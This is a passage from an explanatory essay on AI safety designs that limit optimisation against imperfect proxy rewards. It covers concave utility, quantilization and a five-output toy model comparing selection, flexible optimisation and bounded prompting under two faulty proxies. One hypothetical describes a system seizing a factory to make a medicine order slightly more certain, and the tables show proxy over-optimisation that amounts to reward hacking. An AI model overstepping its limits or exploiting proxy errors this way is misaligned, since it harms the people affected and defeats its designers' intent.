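A designer could also make the objective concave, so that each additional unit of success adds less than the one before. Suppose a system can have 100 for certain or a 50% chance of 300. If it maximises the expected amount, it takes the gamble, which averages 150. If it maximises the expected square root, the certain option is worth 10 and the gamble about 8.7, so it takes the 100. The proponent of risk-averse AI in the Forethought discussion notes that this approach, unlike quantilization, is compatible with maximising expected utility.

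Concavity makes a system avoid long shots, but it never changes the order of two certain outcomes. If a harmful plan is sure to score 110 and an honest one is sure to score 100, the harmful plan's score still has the larger square root. Concavity also doesn't help if the harmful plan is more reliable. A system that only needs to fill one order for medicine may prefer to seize the factory if that raises its chance of success from 99% to 99.9%.

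*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* argues that methods such as quantilization still depend on a proxy utility function, and explores designs without a utility function.

### Five outputs and two faulty proxies

How well a limit works depends on where the proxy's errors are. Wahi illustrates this with a model that has only five possible outputs, so that all the results can be calculated exactly.

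| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, d and e. Proxy B overrates a, the most common one. The base has an average true reward of 0.309.

Wahi compares three methods. Flexible optimisation can change each output's probability separately, using the same exponential formula as the three-answer example. Selection draws up to 4,096 outputs and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Bounded prompting represents an instruction of limited strength and can only multiply each probability by exp(t × f), where t is between −2 and 2, and f is −1, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 for outputs a to e respectively. Wahi doesn't claim that real prompts work like this.

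The next table shows the average true reward. Wahi reports most of the figures, and the others follow from the same formulas.

| Method | Highest under proxy A | Full strength under proxy A | Full strength under proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible optimisation | 0.666 | 0.398 | 0.095 |
| Selection | 0.680 | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| Bounded prompting | 0.607 | 0.603 | 0.042 |

Under proxy A, selection does best with eight draws, when it mostly returns c. With about 90 draws it is already worse than the base, and with thousands it nearly always returns e. Bounded prompting looks much safer only because the limit on t stops it just after its true reward peaks. If t could go up to 4, its true reward would also fall to about 0.40.

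Under proxy B, all three methods make things worse from the start, and at full strength bounded prompting does worse than flexible optimisation. Flexible optimisation keeps some probability on c, whose proxy score is nearly as high as a's. Bounded prompting can adjust only t, and any value of t that favours a also suppresses c. Limiting how far a system can move therefore gives little protection when the error is close to where it starts.

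The other methods also depend on where the errors are. A quantilizer that keeps the top fifth would earn 0.79 under proxy A, more than any of Wahi's three methods. Under proxy B, it would always choose a and earn nothing. Its guarantee holds in both cases but is worthless under proxy B, because the base already produces the overrated output half the time.

Proxy B would fail Laidlaw and colleagues' first test because its correlation with true reward across the base's outputs is −0.43. Proxy A's correlation is 0.93. A developer who knew that figure and chose the number of draws with the highest guaranteed true reward would stop at about ten and get a true reward of 0.67, close to the peak of 0.68. The correlation is hard to estimate, however, because d and e together make up only 4% of the base's outputs. Someone who judged 20 outputs would have a 44% chance of seeing neither.
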